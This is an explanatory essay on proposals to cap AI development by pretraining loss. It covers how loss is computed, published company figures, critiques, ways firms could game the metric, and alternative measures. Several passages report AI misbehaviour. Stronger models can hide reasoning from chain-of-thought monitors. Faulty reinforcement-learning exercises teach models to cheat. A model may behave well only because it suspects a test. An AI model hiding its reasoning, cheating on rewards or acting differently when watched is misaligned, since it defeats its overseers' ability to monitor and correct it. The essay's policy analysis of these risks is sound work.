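Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing and code. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write programs and behave as an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that methods of building AI mostly use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

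To calculate a model's loss, a developer gives the model text it was not trained on, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the developer records the probability the model gave to the token that came next and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the numbers are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

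OpenAI published these scores for its own models for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives the figure for GPT-3.5, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the others. The perplexities assume natural logarithms:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
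| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit.

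The milestone concerns monitoring because developers now watch their models partly through the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A monitor can read it for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki's earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), explains that OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But models with better pretraining can do more without writing any reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that better pretraining and this ability consistently go together. The best reason to choose loss in particular is that, even if it is a poor measure of what a model can do, it may be a fair indicator of how much the model can do without written reasoning.

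The limit could also bind soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI's unreleased models keep improving at the recent rate, their loss will fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, those drops would take about 17 and 28 months. The recent rate is based on less than a year of data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

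### What OpenAI left unset

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into company policy. They wrote that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they recommended perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

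They didn't propose a number for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking it. Pachocki hadn't given a number or a starting date either. A joint promise to stop at a given loss might also count as a restriction of output under antitrust law.

The number is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart. Altman and Brockman want limits relative to human ability, but a loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any known multiple of it. The loss also can't fall to zero, because some text is impossible to predict. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of his proposal. If the floor is near, another drop of 0.05 could mean a much larger gain in capability than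 the last one did.

Developers would also need to agree on what proof allows them to continue. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought, but someone would have to show that the successor worked. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, honouring a limit would mean a long pause, and companies would face growing pressure to accept weak proof.

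### Gains that loss doesn't record

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 reports these figures:

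| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning helped raise the index by 22 points. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

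These comparisons are convincing, and Pachocki doesn't dispute the general point. He himself named advances outside pretraining as a weakness and wanted limits to use "other measurements" too. Kaplan's objection therefore defeats a limit based on loss alone, which is simpler than Pachocki's proposal.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on loss would slow progress. He measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models and used it and their release dates to predict their scores on the Epoch index. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If pretraining stopped improving and nothing else changed, progress would therefore continue at about half speed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

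Half speed would still be a large slowdown. Two years' progress would take nearly four, which is about as much delay as Amodei thinks the world could use. But companies barred from improving pretraining would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, so progress could be faster than Ivanov's estimate. It could also be slower if reinforcement learning stops producing gains without better pretrained models. Ivanov doesn't know whether his result holds for the leading closed models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project say that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

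### How to look worse than you are

A limit on how low a model's loss can go would give companies, which normally want a low loss, a reason to raise it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once. A subtler trick would be to train a model to put 5% of its probability on tokens that never occur. Every correct token would then get 95% of its proper probability, and the loss would rise by 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would score 0.74, above a limit of 0.70, and the company could undo the change in later training. At the recent rate, the trick would hide about four months of progress.

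Companies could also get a worse score by adjusting how training ends, by training a model for something other than predicting the next token, or by letting the format of the test text drift from what the model has learned. Some of these changes have honest uses, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether a company is cheating. Kaplan's stronger point is that customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making it worse. A company could lower its score on a benchmark index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

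Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the worst tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training a suspect model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Such audits would require the kind of access that only embedded evaluators would have. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because developers could improve a crude standard once they had one.

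### Why the two companies' losses are not comparable

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Faisal explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two loss curves but not their heights. Anthropic's lower figure therefore doesn't mean that its model predicts text better.

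Part of the problem is that companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one company cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other cuts it into 200, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy.

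Differences between tokenizers are easy to correct for, since developers can divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Standardizing the test text is harder, because some text is more predictable than other text and OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. It would have to keep the text secret so that companies couldn't train on it, and it would need access to models before anyone else outside the company had used them. Open-weight models are simpler to test, because no one has to grant access. Ivanov measured their loss without asking anyone, and foreign governments could check a released Chinese model in the same way, though only after its developer had finished it.

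### Whether the limit would make training more dangerous

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would redirect the race, much as limits on battleships led navies to build cruisers. Companies would take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train them more intensively with reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary text prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

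He thinks this could produce worse behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so a badly designed exercise can teach it to cheat. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of such exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. On automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining therefore behaved better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, and a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. The comparison also varied the pretraining and not the amount of reinforcement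 learning, so it gives some reason to want strong pretrained models but doesn't show that more reinforcement learning would do harm.

Pachocki has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models hide their reasoning. Kaplan concedes that this happens to some extent, but expects monitoring models to improve too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which researchers at both companies helped to write, notes that discussion of how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. A company can therefore hold either view in good faith, and developers can't yet calculate which stage to slow down.

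### Four other things to measure

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these with embedded evaluators and a waiting period like the one in Amodei's principles for legislation. Others would limit computing power, either for a single training run or for capability research as a whole. Each measure has its own blind spots and exposes different secrets:

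| Measure | What it catches | How a company could get round it | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Better data, designs and methods before reinforcement learning | Make the pretrained model look worse on the test text | How good the company's pretraining is |
| Computing power per training run | Very large runs | Train more efficiently, or move work outside the run that counts | How efficient its methods are, once the model is on sale |
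| Benchmark index | What the finished model can do, whatever the cause | Test with weak settings, or leave useful material out of training | How strong its unreleased models are |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Progress towards recursive self-improvement | Have people approve work they barely read | How it organises research, and how productive it is |
| Allocation of computing power | Effort that goes into new capabilities | Label capability research as safety research | How much computing power it has, and its priorities |

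**Computing power per run.** Laws in California and New York define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, below that threshold. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding it in any single run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that many planned laws relied on the assumption that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs. Computing power is easier to verify than loss, because chips and data centres are physical objects, but a limit of 10²⁶ operations would barely have slowed one of the two leading companies. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold a tenth as high.

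Unlike loss, benchmark indices reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, although OpenAI's loss hardly changed in those years. But a company can calculate an index only after training the model, when a dangerous model would already exist, whereas loss is available before reinforcement learning starts.

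An index also depends on what developers choose to train on and how they run the tests. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that choosing training documents that resemble a benchmark raises a model's score on it, so a company that wanted a lower score could leave such documents out. If customers wanted the same skills, this would make the model less useful to them. Changing the test settings could lower the score with less of a sacrifice. Settings already differ in Kaplan's chart, which compares Claude models under Anthropic's best internal settings with OpenAI's models under public ones.

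**The share of research done by AI** is the measure closest to the danger that both companies emphasise, but it has no obvious unit. AI can write most of a company's code while people still choose the experiments. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. By contrast, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from an outside test that AI can't yet automate AI research. Both can be true, because a tool can double researchers' speed without replacing them. A limit on "automation" would therefore have to specify whether it applied to speeding up researchers or replacing them.

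**Allocation of computing power.** Gan's common rule cuts the share of computing power that companies use for capability research. Its main advantage over a limit on loss is that it slows the discovery of new methods. Under a limit on loss, a company could spend a year finding better ways to train and then use all of them in its first run after the limit ended, or sooner if it broke its promise. Anyone who stole the methods could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues call such a store of unused progress an overhang. An allocation rule has an overhang too, because companies can move their chips back to capability research.

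It would also be difficult to classify the research. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general AI progress. His example is training models on human feedback, which was key to making early AI assistants. An inspector in 2020 could reasonably have classified that work as either alignment research or general AI research.

### What companies are willing to show each other

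Rivalry affects whether developers publish their measurements, even before anyone agrees on a limit. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses "took some consideration", because they show competitors where the company stands. He decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. Kaplan then published Anthropic's curve, calling this "responding in kind". The curve included three unreleased models. The best of them scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

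These twelve days fit the assurance game, in which one side's openness gives the other a reason to follow. Public pressure may also explain Anthropic's reply, since Mowshowitz and others had called on it to publish. The charts contain roughly the information that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need, because they show what a rival has built before it goes on sale. But an executive who learns from them that a competitor has a much stronger model in reserve may decide to hurry, as Armstrong's model predicts in a close race.

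A month earlier, Anthropic had been more guarded, redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. A company might give this reason because it wants the whole field to slow down or because it wants to stay ahead, and the redaction alone can't show which motive mattered more. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the hidden pages included Anthropic's losses, but says he has no inside knowledge. If he is right, Anthropic thought this information too sensitive to publish in November but published it in December, after its main rival had published similar information.

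The redactions also show how an evaluator can report on a company without publishing all the company's secrets. METR saw the evidence and published its estimate, so rivals learned how fast Anthropic was improving without learning its methods. But rivals can't check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust it. They would have more reason to trust METR than Anthropic's own reports. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

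### Whether each company prefers the measure that suits it

OpenAI proposed a measure that would make Anthropic look closer to the limit unless it was adjusted for tokens. In reply, Anthropic objected to limiting pretraining, at a time when its own losses were falling quickly. A suspicious reader could conclude that each company wanted to restrain the other.

Other facts point the opposite way. A limit near 0.70 would stop OpenAI within months if its recent progress continued. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, three points below Fable 5.2. A common limit on the index might well stop Anthropic first, though the different test settings make that uncertain. The lower computing threshold that Anthropic wants would also cover more of its own models. Some of the preferences predate the dispute. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes researchers at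 OpenAI who already preferred loss to benchmarks, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had previously said it preferred testing capabilities.

Measuring capability is scientifically difficult. Loss missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3, a weakness Pachocki had listed himself. That difficulty could also suit a company's commercial interests, but no published evidence settles how much those interests influenced either company. An outside evaluator could narrow the question by testing both companies' newest models on the same secret text and benchmarks, with the same settings. The results would show which company each proposed limit would stop first. If that company still supported the limit, self-interest would be a poor explanation for its choice.
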